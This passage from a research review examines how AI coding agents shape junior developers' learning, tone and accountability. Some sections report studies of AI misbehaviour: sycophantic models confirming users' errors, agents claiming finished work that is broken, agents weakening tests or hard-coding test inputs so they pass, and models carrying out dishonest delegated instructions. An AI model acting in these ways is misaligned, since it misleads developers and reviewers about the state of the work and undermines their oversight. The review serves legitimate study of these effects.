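An intern interviewed for *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson, 2026) saw asking AI as a courtesy because it spared experienced colleagues basic questions. Two juniors told Feng and colleagues that they used the time AI saved them to talk to coworkers more, mainly about design questions with no single right answer. Newcomers are likely to learn most from this kind of conversation.

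There is some evidence that working with AI feels a little like having company. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with commercial and research professionals outside software, participants who used AI reported more positive emotions, and the researchers suggest that AI can fill part of a teammate's social and motivational role. But a newcomer can enjoy working with an agent without feeling part of a team or getting to know many colleagues. A technical lead whom Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed felt isolated from coworkers by working only with AI, much as the students in Hou and colleagues' study did.

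Asking an agent that doesn't judge has other drawbacks. A junior who asks an agent for fear of ridicule never finds out whether the team would have ridiculed the question. If a team does neglect its juniors, a manager is less likely to notice, because the juniors are no longer visibly stuck. Some judgment is also useful. One senior in Feng and colleagues' study asks juniors why they chose an approach and what they expect to happen next, and complained that current models tend to agree uncritically. Another tests his understanding by going back and forth with Claude until it agrees that he has understood. This test is less reliable if the model agrees too early.

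Junior developers therefore have the most reason to ask an agent when they would otherwise get no answer, and when they can check the answer themselves. They have less reason to when approachable colleagues would have answered the same question and added something.

### Less contact, or different contact?

*From Disruptions to Discussions* offers some evidence that agents replace conversations between colleagues, and some that they shift those conversations toward harder questions without making them less frequent. Of the 131 developers surveyed, 51% said they now ask AI for technical help they would once have asked a person for. Only 28% agreed that interruptions had become rarer, while 32% disagreed and 40% were neutral. Developers on teams that had built AI fully into their work were more likely to report fewer interruptions. The conversations that remained were more often about clarifying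 things, reasoning together and weighing alternatives.

In *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI use and human contact can rise together. They surveyed 152 software professionals who used AI and looked for links between that use and "community smells", which are recurring signs that a team communicates badly, such as knowledge that only one or two people hold. People who used AI in a discerning way also consulted colleagues more about their expertise, and those who consulted colleagues more reported fewer community smells. In coordinating work, AI use was linked to better communication but not to how often people interacted.

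Their explanation starts from transactive memory, a group's shared awareness of who knows what. Members keep this awareness up to date by asking each other questions. When Jonah asks Piotr about the calendar, he learns about the calendar and also that Piotr is the person to ask about calendars.

However, the survey measured AI use, consultation and team problems through the same people's answers. The researchers assumed from theory which of these influences which, then used a statistical model to estimate the strength of each assumed link from how the answers varied together. A well-run team might encourage both careful AI use and plenty of discussion without either causing the other. Everyone surveyed used AI, so the results also can't show how they compare with developers who don't.

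Interviews suggest ways AI use could improve conversations between colleagues. A developer at a small Italian company, quoted in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), found discussions with colleagues more effective after first exploring an unfamiliar topic with an AI assistant. Ribeiro and colleagues, who interviewed 13 people at four companies in February 2026, heard about teams that consult AI together: during a conversation, someone opens a chat and asks it the question, and everyone considers the reply. A newcomer could learn a good deal from hearing experienced colleagues critique that reply.

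In the same interviews, another intern reported now asking AI instead of colleagues and working mostly alone. A test lead with 14 years of experience said that developers used to learn by sharing their experiences with code, and that this had become much rarer. The researchers concluded that mentoring had weakened, though they interviewed people individually and did not observe the teams at work.

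These accounts would fit Annunziata and colleagues' survey if experienced developers use AI to prepare for conversations while newcomers use it to avoid them. Testing this would require counting juniors' and seniors' conversations separately, before and after their teams adopted agents. Feng and colleagues interviewed both groups but gave them different tasks, and they warn against comparing the groups directly.

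Some contact between colleagues has proved hard to replace. For *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 members of an organisation that assembles remote teams for short software projects, and ten of them again two years later. In early 2023 they hoped that AI would detect when a teammate had stopped communicating or a project was falling behind. By early 2025 they used it mainly for their own coding and writing. They still relied on email and chat to check progress and clear up misunderstandings, and teammates still stopped contributing without anyone noticing in time.

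They had come to judge each other differently. They expected colleagues to use AI to keep up, to be open about it, and to be able to explain whatever they delivered. Xiao and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three years of experience, so the study provides no direct evidence of how newcomers learn these expectations. But these are colleagues' expectations, so a junior who takes most questions to an agent has fewer chances to discover them.

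Agents seem to replace simple questions but leave much of the harder discussion to colleagues. That is reassuring for experienced developers, who already know their colleagues and their team's habits, but juniors often got into conversations only by asking simple questions. When a junior asks what a function does, a senior may add that nobody changes it on a Friday, or that the function was the senior's own mistake. Follow-up exchanges were also a large part of what engineers in the proximity study lost when their offices closed. A team could keep all its important discussions and still lose most of what seniors add to their answers, and few people would notice because nobody had asked for it.

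### Questions that nobody else reads

Annunziata and colleagues describe developers shifting from coworkers, documentation and public sites such as Stack Overflow towards language models. One practical reason, according to junior developers in Feng and colleagues' study, was that they could paste a long error log into an AI tool, whereas a search engine could not handle it and Stack Overflow lacked the context to help.

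A question on a public site stays there with its rival answers and people's objections to them, so a newcomer who never posts can still see how developers disagree. Developers in *From Disruptions to Discussions* said that AI tends to give a single consolidated answer, without the range of views that colleagues offer. Anyone who asks in public risks the reception David got, so a shy beginner may well prefer the agent. But other people with the same problem can't read the beginner's exchange with the agent and have to ask again.

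Inside a company, colleagues can see some of these private questions in an agent's records. In the last phase of Feng and colleagues' study, each senior developer reviewed a junior's work for about 12 minutes. One saw a junior ask for fix after fix without reading the results and called it a "prompting spiral". Another read a question about a single function and guessed that the junior who asked it felt overwhelmed by the code. Three of the five seniors wanted juniors to combine AI with basic tools, such as searching the files themselves or reading the program's logs.

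The seniors' criticisms did not always match the results. The junior who fixed all three bugs fastest, in 13 minutes, was still told that two of the early prompts should have been one clear description of the problem. As mentors do, the seniors judged how juniors worked as well as whether they succeeded. However, their guesses about what juniors were thinking may have been wrong.

They also disagreed about whether to look at prompts at all. Some valued the prompt history because it showed a junior's reasoning when they had no time to sit with them, and two preferred to sit with the junior whenever they could. Another compared examining someone's prompts to questioning their use of Stack Overflow. He also wanted to know whether juniors read the agent's output before accepting it, which a prompt history doesn't show but a colleague at the next desk might have noticed.

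## What tone do agents set, and do people adopt it?

Coding agents mostly write politely. When they review code, they usually state a problem and its fix together, whereas human reviewers often ask questions. People adjust their wording to an AI model while they talk to it. In one set of experiments, a flattering model made people less willing to apologise to someone else. There seems to be no study that observes junior developers both in their sessions with an agent and in their later conversations with colleagues. The closest evidence comes from chat logs, podcasts, customer support and private quarrels.

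### How agents describe their work

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida et al., 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents. OpenAI's Codex made small changes and described them with headings and lists. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot made large changes and wrote long descriptions, Claude Code with emoji and Copilot with blocks of code. Cursor wrote plain text with many polite phrases, and Devin split its work into many small steps. A newcomer's idea of a normal pull request description may therefore depend on which agent their employer pays for.

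The researchers measured politeness by counting 15 expressions, such as "thank", "sorry" and "happy to", per 1,000 characters. This count misses much of what makes a description considerate, such as telling the reviewer which file to read first. They also compared the agents only with each other, so the study can't show whether agents are more polite than people.

Agents' politeness did not clearly lead people to reply politely. Cursor's pull requests received the highest proportion of negative comments but also had the second-highest merge rate, at 65%, after Codex at 83%. Watanabe and colleagues point out that negative comments were often about presentation, and that differences in the tasks or projects could explain such patterns.

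Many of the descriptions probably had few readers. Only 22% of the pull requests received a comment from a reviewer, and half of the completed Codex ones were merged or closed within about a minute. In those cases the person who ran the agent may simply have accepted its work. A newcomer who sees careful descriptions throughout such a project could reasonably conclude that they are a formality.

### What agents write when they review

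*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations, each attached to particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. A language model classified the comments, and one of the researchers checked samples by hand. The study counted code as human-written if a person's account had submitted it, so some of that code may have come from an agent.

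| | Human reviewer | Agent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First comment on human-written code asks a question | 43% | 4% |
| First comment on human-written code names a weakness and proposes a fix, without a question | 31% | 88% |
| Suggested code that authors adopted, all projects | 57% | 17% |

One human reviewer asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" A question like this requires the author to give a reason and allows for the possibility that the reviewer has missed something. It can also be a polite way of saying "put it back", and a newcomer may not know which is meant. An agent's comment is easier to act on, but it is usually the last one in the discussion. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that agents started had no second comment, whereas about half of those in which people reviewed human-written code did have one.

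Agents also share little knowledge about the project. More than 95% of their comments suggested improvements or reported defects. Among human reviewers, 4–6% of comments explained a concept or convention, or pointed to something useful, such as an existing file to copy. Zhong and colleagues took these categories from Bacchelli and Bird, who had found that about 2% of review comments at Microsoft shared knowledge in this way. By this measure human reviewers rarely teach either, so newcomers may lose more from the lack of questions.

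Agents' comments scored lower for readability than people's, averaging 43–44 against 67–73 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean easier text. The formula gives higher scores to short words and sentences, so a curt "Why this?" scores better than a careful explanation. Some of the gap may be due to people writing less.

None of these habits is inevitable. Cursor's review agent pointed out a weakness without proposing a fix in 86% of its comments, while the other agents usually proposed one. A company could presumably instruct its agent to ask the author for a reason before suggesting anything.

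Newcomers also see how other people talk to agents. In one long exchange that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it could not. The reviewer told it to say so before making such offers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, a 2026 study of developers' replies to agents' review comments, found that developers most often rejected a comment because the code was intentional (112 discussions) and next most often because the suggestion was incorrect (67). Core members of a project gave 81 of the 112 explanations about intent, but slightly fewer than half of the corrections. This makes sense, because someone on the edge of a project can often see that a statement is false without knowing why the code was written that way. It is still unclear whether people who are blunt with agents become blunter with each other.

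### How rude are human reviewers?

Human reviewers can be unpleasant in ways that agents rarely are, although at least one agent has attacked a maintainer. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) describes earlier research on destructive criticism and "pushback", or interpersonal conflict during a review, both of which reduce productivity and damage relationships. On the Linux mailing list, the main causes of incivility were inappropriate feedback from maintainers and breaches of the community's conventions. Among developers in companies, the main causes were excessive workloads and poor code. Newcomers are likely to write weaker code and break conventions they haven't learned yet, so they may face more incivility than experienced developers do.

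People who report bugs write toxic comments too, not just senior developers. *Silent Is Not Actually Silent* (2025) examined 81 toxic comments in discussions of bug reports, and the person who reported the bug wrote 41 of them. One was a complaint about the "mindboggling" number of hours wasted on a piece of software. In 24 cases more toxic comments followed, and maintainers enforced the project's code of conduct in only three. A newcomer reading these threads would learn that people often get away with toxic comments.

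Most reviews are probably nothing like this. Zhong and colleagues' language model labelled almost every comment as kind, whether a person or an agent had written it. The model evidently used that label too freely to pick up small differences in tone, but the result suggests that open abuse was uncommon in those projects. An agent therefore spares newcomers some bad experiences without necessarily being much kinder than an ordinary reviewer. That is still a substantial benefit for someone who would otherwise have been treated as David was on the Python list.

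### Do people start to write like the model?

People in conversation unconsciously pick up each other's wording, which linguists call convergence. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked for it in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. She sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and compared the English ones with two collections of conversations between people.

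Her measure is the probability that a reply contains some feature when the message before it did, minus the overall probability that the speaker's replies contain it. If someone uses a negative word such as "not" in 20% of replies overall, but in 28% of replies to messages that contain one, the score is 0.08. Blevins averaged these scores over types of small grammatical words, and separately over common nouns.

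| English conversations | Grammatical words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, towards the model | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |
| ChatGPT, towards its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |

Users adapted to the model about as much as people adapt to each other, and slightly more than people did in technical support, the closer comparison for programmers. The model adapted about twice as much as its users did on grammatical words and three times as much on nouns. It also adapted more than they did in all the other languages.

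This makes a model a less steady example than a good colleague. When Jonah asked who wrote this rubbish, Marit answered in her own words. A model would be more likely than a person to repeat "rubbish". This is an extrapolation, since Blevins studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older models, and today's coding agents may keep more firmly to their own style. Someone can also copy a model's nouns without copying its patient tone. Her measure covers only the immediate reply, so it can't show whether users kept the model's wording after closing the chat.

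Researchers can look for longer-lasting effects in speech rather than writing, because a written text may contain sentences that a model produced. Earlier research had already found that academic talks contained more of the words AI models overuse, but speakers may read talks from a script. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore used unscripted science and technology podcasts. They collected 1,326 episodes, half from before 2022 and half from after it, with about 22 million words in total.

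Twenty of 34 words associated with AI occurred in the podcasts. Their use rose by an average of roughly 23%, compared with a statistically insignificant 3% for synonyms. Only five of the 20 rose significantly on their own, including "surpass", "boast" and "strategically", while "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. "Delve", the best-known example, rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but that increase could be due to chance.

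Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise. One of the five words was "align", and people who discuss AI often talk about aligning it with human values, so a change of topic could explain part of the result. Lex Fridman's podcast, the largest in the sample, also contributed 3.6 million words after 2022, up from 2.3 million before. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the podcasts show people picking up vocabulary, which is very different from learning how to tell a colleague about a mistake.

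### Customer support with and without suggestions

The best workplace evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, as a software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant read each customer chat and drew on the conversations of the company's best performers to suggest replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. On average, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more.

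The researchers also compared how people wrote, using a score that is 1 when two texts have the same meaning. Before workers had the assistant, their chats scored 0.67 against their own chats from another month. Less skilled workers' chats scored 0.55 against those of highly skilled workers, and this rose to 0.61 among workers with the assistant. The less skilled also changed their writing more than the highly skilled did. This looks like the effect of a good mentor, since the assistant's suggestions included showing more empathy and pausing to recap.

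However, workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and following one often meant pasting it in. Two people who paste similar sentences will sound more alike even if neither has learned anything. Customers' topics may also have changed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the comparison "only suggestive".

The researchers used outages of the assistant to test what workers had learned. When an outage came one month after a worker started using the assistant, the worker's chats were hardly any faster than before they had it. After three months, chats during an outage were clearly faster, even without its suggestions. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement, but those who had often ignored them did not.

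These outages come closer than anything else here to testing whether an effect lasts once the AI is gone. But the researchers measured only how long the chats took, not whether workers still showed the extra empathy, and workers might have been faster because they had learned the product. The estimates are also imprecise because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual problems.

In this company, workers of different skill levels followed the suggestions at similar rates. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a large difference: the weakest fifth of workers followed 39% of suggestions and the strongest fifth followed 18%. If software is like Alibaba, juniors will take up more of an agent's wording than seniors do. They may also get less feedback on it than support workers, who see how the customer reacts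 to a borrowed sentence, because a junior who forwards an agent's reply to a reviewer may get only a "thanks" and a merge.

### Agents that agree too much

An agent that agrees with newcomers can also affect how they treat other people. This tendency to agree, called sycophancy, comes at least partly from training. Companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was excessively flattering. It attributed the flattery to a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

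*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested how common sycophancy was across 11 AI models. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

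They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight rounds. Afterwards, all participants rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour.

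| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

The percentages compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who got disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got approval. This may be because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

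Neither a warm style nor the label made a significant difference to these judgments, which suggests that approval affected people and friendliness did not. An agent that takes Jonah's side against Piotr might therefore do harm even if its tone is dry, but a courteous agent that tells him he was unfair should not.

The experiments had no neutral group, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, so flattery alone may not explain all of the 28% and 10%. The comparison is still useful if the alternative to the agent is a colleague like Marit, who would have told Jonah that he was wrong. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised.

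Participants rated replies from the model that flattered them 9–15% higher in quality, trusted that model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it "objective" or "honest". Juniors who already prefer an agent because it doesn't judge them could easily mistake flattery for honesty too.

### Sycophancy about code

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying newcomers at work. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on the same model and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions, but the researchers instructed one to agree with the student. Students achieved 4.8% of the possible improvement with the agreeable chatbot, which was not statistically different from zero, and 49.3% with the other. They spent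 47% of their time with the agreeable chatbot acting on unhelpful advice that confirmed their own mistakes, compared with 3% with the other.

Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and several blamed their own questions for the difference. One said they no longer talked to teaching assistants or professors, and expected the chatbot to correct them if they were wrong. The experiment exaggerates the contrast, since ordinary chatbots are not given a list of the user's misconceptions or told to confirm errors. The students also had to write down their theories before they began. In earlier trials, the two chatbots behaved much alike when people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, which suggests that asking open questions could be an easy precaution against an overly agreeable chatbot.

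Several studies from 2026 found similar problems without building a flatterer on purpose:

- *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested whether models can recognise code smells, which are signs of poor design. Leading questions reversed up to 72% of a model's verdicts on unchanged code, and models could agree with a confident but false assumption more than 90% of the time.
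- *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that agents kept editing sound code when someone prompted them to continue, even after recognising that the work was complete. They sometimes removed code that they had added a few turns earlier.
- *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents damaged correct work after a user falsely accused them of an error.

AI reviewers can also be too harsh. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models tend to reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. Models' tendency to find faults when asked to look for them may be related to their tendency to accept faults they are told about. A newcomer who often sees both could come to expect criticism whatever the quality of the work, and to expect it to be withdrawn if they object. An agent's ready apology is also a poor example of admitting a mistake, because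 the agent may apologise when it has made none.

### From the agent to a colleague

Suppose Jonah's agent drafts courteous replies to Piotr for a year. Researchers have shown that agents have recognisable ways of writing, and that users pick up some of a model's words during a chat. We can only infer that Jonah would then use the agent's manner when he writes to Piotr himself. The podcast findings are consistent with this, but they concern vocabulary and their cause is uncertain. We can also only infer that he would keep the manner without the agent, because the study of outages measured only speed.

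The evidence on sycophancy requires fewer of these inferences, because Cheng and colleagues directly measured how people intended to treat someone else. We still have to infer that a dispute about code works like a private quarrel, and that the effect adds up over many conversations rather than fading. A code dispute may differ because Piotr can answer back and Jonah will need his approval again next week, whereas the people in the experiments could avoid involving the other person. Jonah also has to tell the agent about the dispute, and much of what he asks it will be about calendars instead.

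Code review records alone can't show whether juniors adopt an agent's tone. If juniors' replies became politer after their teams started using agents, the agents might have written those replies. Researchers would need messages that juniors wrote without help, or recordings of meetings, from before and after the juniors began using an agent. They would also need to compare these juniors with similar ones who used agents less, and to look at how juniors disagreed and apologised as well as how often they said thank you.

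## What do newcomers learn about answering for their code?

Developers learn to answer for their code partly because colleagues can ask them to explain it in code review. When an AI model does the reviewing, developers say they still feel responsible, but only to themselves. That may be enough for an experienced developer with settled standards, but a newcomer is still acquiring them. Newcomers also see mixed examples. Developers widely agree that a human must answer for an agent's work, yet in one survey half of agent users said they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand. Many reviewers, though, now demand more explanation when they think an agent wrote the code. Nobody seems to have followed newcomers over time to find out which of these lessons they learn.

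### How review spreads responsibility

*Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) analysed interviews with 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The engineers gave four main reasons: their own standards, integrity, pride in good work and reputation. One said that management would never ask whether the code was clean, but new developers wouldn't be able to understand it if it wasn't. All but four of the interviews came from the same group's earlier study, *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), so the two papers' similar findings are not independent evidence.

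The researchers then held four online focus groups in February 2024, each with five or six paid developers. Participants played roles such as junior developer and team lead, which the researchers tried to match to their real experience. They spent an hour discussing their reviews of a piece of code, then an hour discussing ChatGPT's review.

During the first hour, participants described responsibility as shared. One said that when he approved a change, he was "on the line" along with its author. Marit followed the same norm when she told the team she too had missed the problem with the sales report. Participants also toned down their pride so they could accept criticism, though they still liked to show each other what they knew.

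Alami et al. conclude that accountability begins with the person writing the code and becomes collective once colleagues review it. Part of their evidence is that people said "I" in the interviews and "we" in the groups. This is weak evidence, since people asked about their own motives will mostly say "I". The group members also did not work together and were not going to, so they had less to lose than real colleagues do. Sharing responsibility can even weaken accountability, if the author relies on the reviewer to find faults and the reviewer assumes that the author has tested everything.

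### When the reviewer is an AI model

In the second hour, participants praised ChatGPT's reviews. One said ChatGPT had raised security problems he might not have considered. But they did not feel answerable to it. One participant said that with an AI reviewer she would be "the only person responsible", while another expected less accountability because nobody's reputation would be at stake. Both could be right, since the author would be solely responsible but nobody would hold her to it.

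Some also distrusted ChatGPT because it had not seen the rest of the codebase. That objection is weaker than it was in early 2024, because today's agents can read the whole codebase, but the objection about reputation doesn't depend on how good the model is.

Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement in Code Review*, looked more closely at how engineers react to human and AI reviewers. Twenty engineers each submitted their own code in 2024 and received anonymous reviews, usually two or three, from other participants. The researchers interviewed them about these reviews and about one by ChatGPT. In August 2025, the researchers interviewed 15 of the engineers again about a new ChatGPT review tailored to each engineer's preferences for tone, format and length.

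Reviews by people provoked stronger feelings, both good and bad, than ChatGPT's did. The engineers enjoyed praise, and some called other reviews "harsh" or "brutal". Thirteen dealt with criticism by asking the reviewer what they meant, and 11 by reminding themselves that the comment was about the code. Two became defensive, and two avoided reviewers they expected to be unpleasant. Some engineers used more than one approach. ChatGPT's politeness made its criticism easier to take, and one engineer was glad that he didn't have to worry about upsetting it. Its first reviews took more effort to read because they were long and sometimes missed the context, but engineers found the tailored ones easier.

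The engineers' sense of accountability changed too. They saw correcting colleagues and being corrected by them as part of the job. One said that with ChatGPT he had "no one to blame but myself", and another always checked its advice elsewhere before acting on it. The engagement study describes this as a shift from feeling obliged to other people to feeling responsible for meeting their own standards.

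These engineers did not sound careless, but they already had standards to rely on. Only two of the 20 had less than three years' experience. A newcomer whose code goes mainly to an AI reviewer has to decide alone how much checking is enough, perhaps before any colleague has told them they check too little. Human reviewers do not always teach accountability either. One engineer said that his team knew which two colleagues were "extremely picky" and sent their own code to other reviewers, a habit that a junior on that team would learn.

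Most newcomers will probably still have a person to answer to. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies and found that 47% expected to spend more time on review in five years, while 23% expected to spend less. Several thought that AI would make a first pass and that people would remain responsible, partly for legal reasons. One expected to have to review both the code and the AI's review of it. A reviewer with that much to read may have little time to question a junior developer.

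### What developers approve

Ververs and colleagues analysed the writing of four well-known early adopters of coding agents: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. The four developers handed over much of the programming but kept decisions about requirements and design. The researchers describe accountability in their accounts as "firmly human". A newcomer who reads their blogs would learn that using an agent doesn't reduce what a developer has to answer for.

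A newcomer who watches ordinary agent users might learn something different. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 of these users in August and September 2026 about the code that agents write and the actions agents take along the way. An agent may stop mid-task to ask permission to run a command or read a file. Reviewing the finished code won't necessarily show that a command deleted data or that reading a file exposed a password.

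About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across all respondents, 21% often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files this way, and 36% did so for requests to use the internet or outside tools.

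The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one type of action quickly, which can be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless. The answers are also self-reported, and the respondents are not a representative sample. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered suspiciously fast. They did not report newcomers' approvals separately.

Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Warning newcomers about accidents may therefore do little to change what they approve. People who inspected line-by-line comparisons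 of old and new code were more careful with four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands.

Half of the survey's respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Almost as many, 46%, worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. This suggests that many agent users feel accountable for such code but sometimes approve it anyway. Those who approved it more readily also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others.

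The four engineers write on their blogs about what developers ought to do, but a newcomer who sits next to a colleague approving agents' requests all afternoon will probably give more weight to what the colleague does. Colleagues also have little chance to correct one another's approvals, since only 20% of respondents said they kept or checked records of their agents' actions.

### Hiding the agent's part

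Newcomers can learn from colleagues' use of AI only if they know about it. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 people in fields including IT, law and creative work. Interviewees could see the ability to remove signs of AI use from their work as evidence of expertise, whereas earlier research had attributed such hiding to shame or a wish for status. People who hid their AI use also gave colleagues fewer chances to learn from it.

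The interviewees' view has some merit, because someone who rewrites an AI model's draft until it suits the client may have shown that they understand the client. Deleting only the words that suggest AI wrote it shows much less, and a colleague who sees only the result can't tell which happened. The study was not mainly about programmers, and everyone in it had more than a year's experience in their role.

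On a software team, this attitude could mislead newcomers in two ways. If Marit and Piotr don't mention their agents, Jonah may compare his agent-assisted code to what he assumes is their unaided work, and conclude that good developers don't need help. He may also start to avoid questions. If he hides that an agent wrote a function, he has a reason to hope Piotr won't ask about it, even though reviewers use such questions to make people answer for their code. Some open-source projects now require contributors to disclose AI use, which at least shows newcomers that they may admit it.

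### The agent's own conduct

Agents set an example too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents often saw an agent report that it had finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and 39% often got output that looked plausible but was wrong.

A novice would often miss such problems, and cheating by the agent could be just as hard to notice. An agent could, for example, weaken a test until it passes, or write code that handles only the exact inputs in the test. In both cases Jonah would see a message that all tests had passed. To catch this, he would have to suspect that something was wrong, open the test and know what it should have checked. Even among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code from agents. Most of the students in the experiment with an agreeable chatbot described earlier did not notice the flattery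 either.

If Jonah doesn't notice the cheating, he can't imitate it, but he will have put his name to a false claim about his work and may have to explain it when Piotr finds the problem. If he does notice, he has to choose between reporting it and keeping the convenient result. In a private session, no colleague sees him make that choice or can say something about it.

An agent can also set a good example by reporting plainly that it could not make a test pass. A newcomer who reads such reports could learn that they don't need to hide unfinished work.

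### Does delegation loosen responsibility?

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) summarises two ideas from outside software engineering that help explain what could go wrong when people hand work to agents. The first is the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described. If an operator can't fully predict what a machine will do, the usual conditions for holding the operator responsible are not met, and the machine can't bear responsibility either. By this argument, Jonah would not really be to blame for a fault he could not have foreseen.

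This argument is stronger for agents' actions than for their code. Jonah can read a proposed change, run it and ask about it before Piotr merges it, so he doesn't need to predict what the agent will write. A command, however, takes effect as soon as it runs. Yet many careful code reviewers in the survey approved actions without close inspection.

The second idea is Elish's moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the nearest human operator, in Elish's account, absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Junior developers seem vulnerable to this because their names are on the pull requests, even though a manager may have chosen the agent, set the deadline and encouraged everyone to work faster.

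Farrag and Saber found a similar arrangement in the documents of companies that sell agents. They examined 121 items, including terms of service and product documentation. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that can evaluate a change itself and record an approval if the risk is below a set threshold. In the documentation they collected, they found no feature that would record whether the user had done the checking that the terms require. They studied documents, not actual failures, so we don't know whether juniors really get the blame. They also point out that even before agents, approvals didn't record what a reviewer had understood.

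The two ideas predict different lessons for newcomers. Newcomers may learn that accountability is optional if nobody answers for an agent's mistakes. But if a junior is blamed for something they couldn't control, other newcomers may learn to keep their names off risky work.

Some of the best evidence that delegating tasks can make people less honest comes from experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025). Participants instructed a machine to do a task, such as reporting a die roll, in which cheating could earn them more money. They sought more cheating when they could set a broad goal or train the machine on examples instead of spelling out what it should do. This happened whether they chose to delegate or had to. Language models were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest written instructions. Specific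 prohibitions made the models less likely to comply but usually did not eliminate the cheating.

"Make the tests pass" is also a broad goal, and a developer who gives an agent this instruction can benefit from a shortcut without having asked for one. But the comparison is limited, because a false die roll earned participants money and caused them no trouble later, whereas a developer who accepts a rigged test may have to repair the fault. Colleagues may also look at the code, and nobody in the experiments faced a reviewer like Piotr.

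Other research suggests that people can stop feeling like authors without giving up responsibility. In the essay *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a model that adds a division by zero to a university's enrolment system. A developer approves the change after a careless look, and a student can't enrol. Knowing that the model wrote the faulty line doesn't settle who should have caught it or who must now get the student enrolled. Camargo cites a study of 30 people by Seo, Deldari and Mentis. When AI contributed more, participants felt the code was less theirs, but their willingness to be accountable for systems in real use stayed fairly stable.

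That study is reassuring, but accepting responsibility in a study has no consequences. It is harder after a failure, when a developer can blame the agent. The agent may even make shifting the blame easier, since in the experiments on sycophancy, people who received a model's approval were less willing to apologise.

### What reviewers ask of a named author

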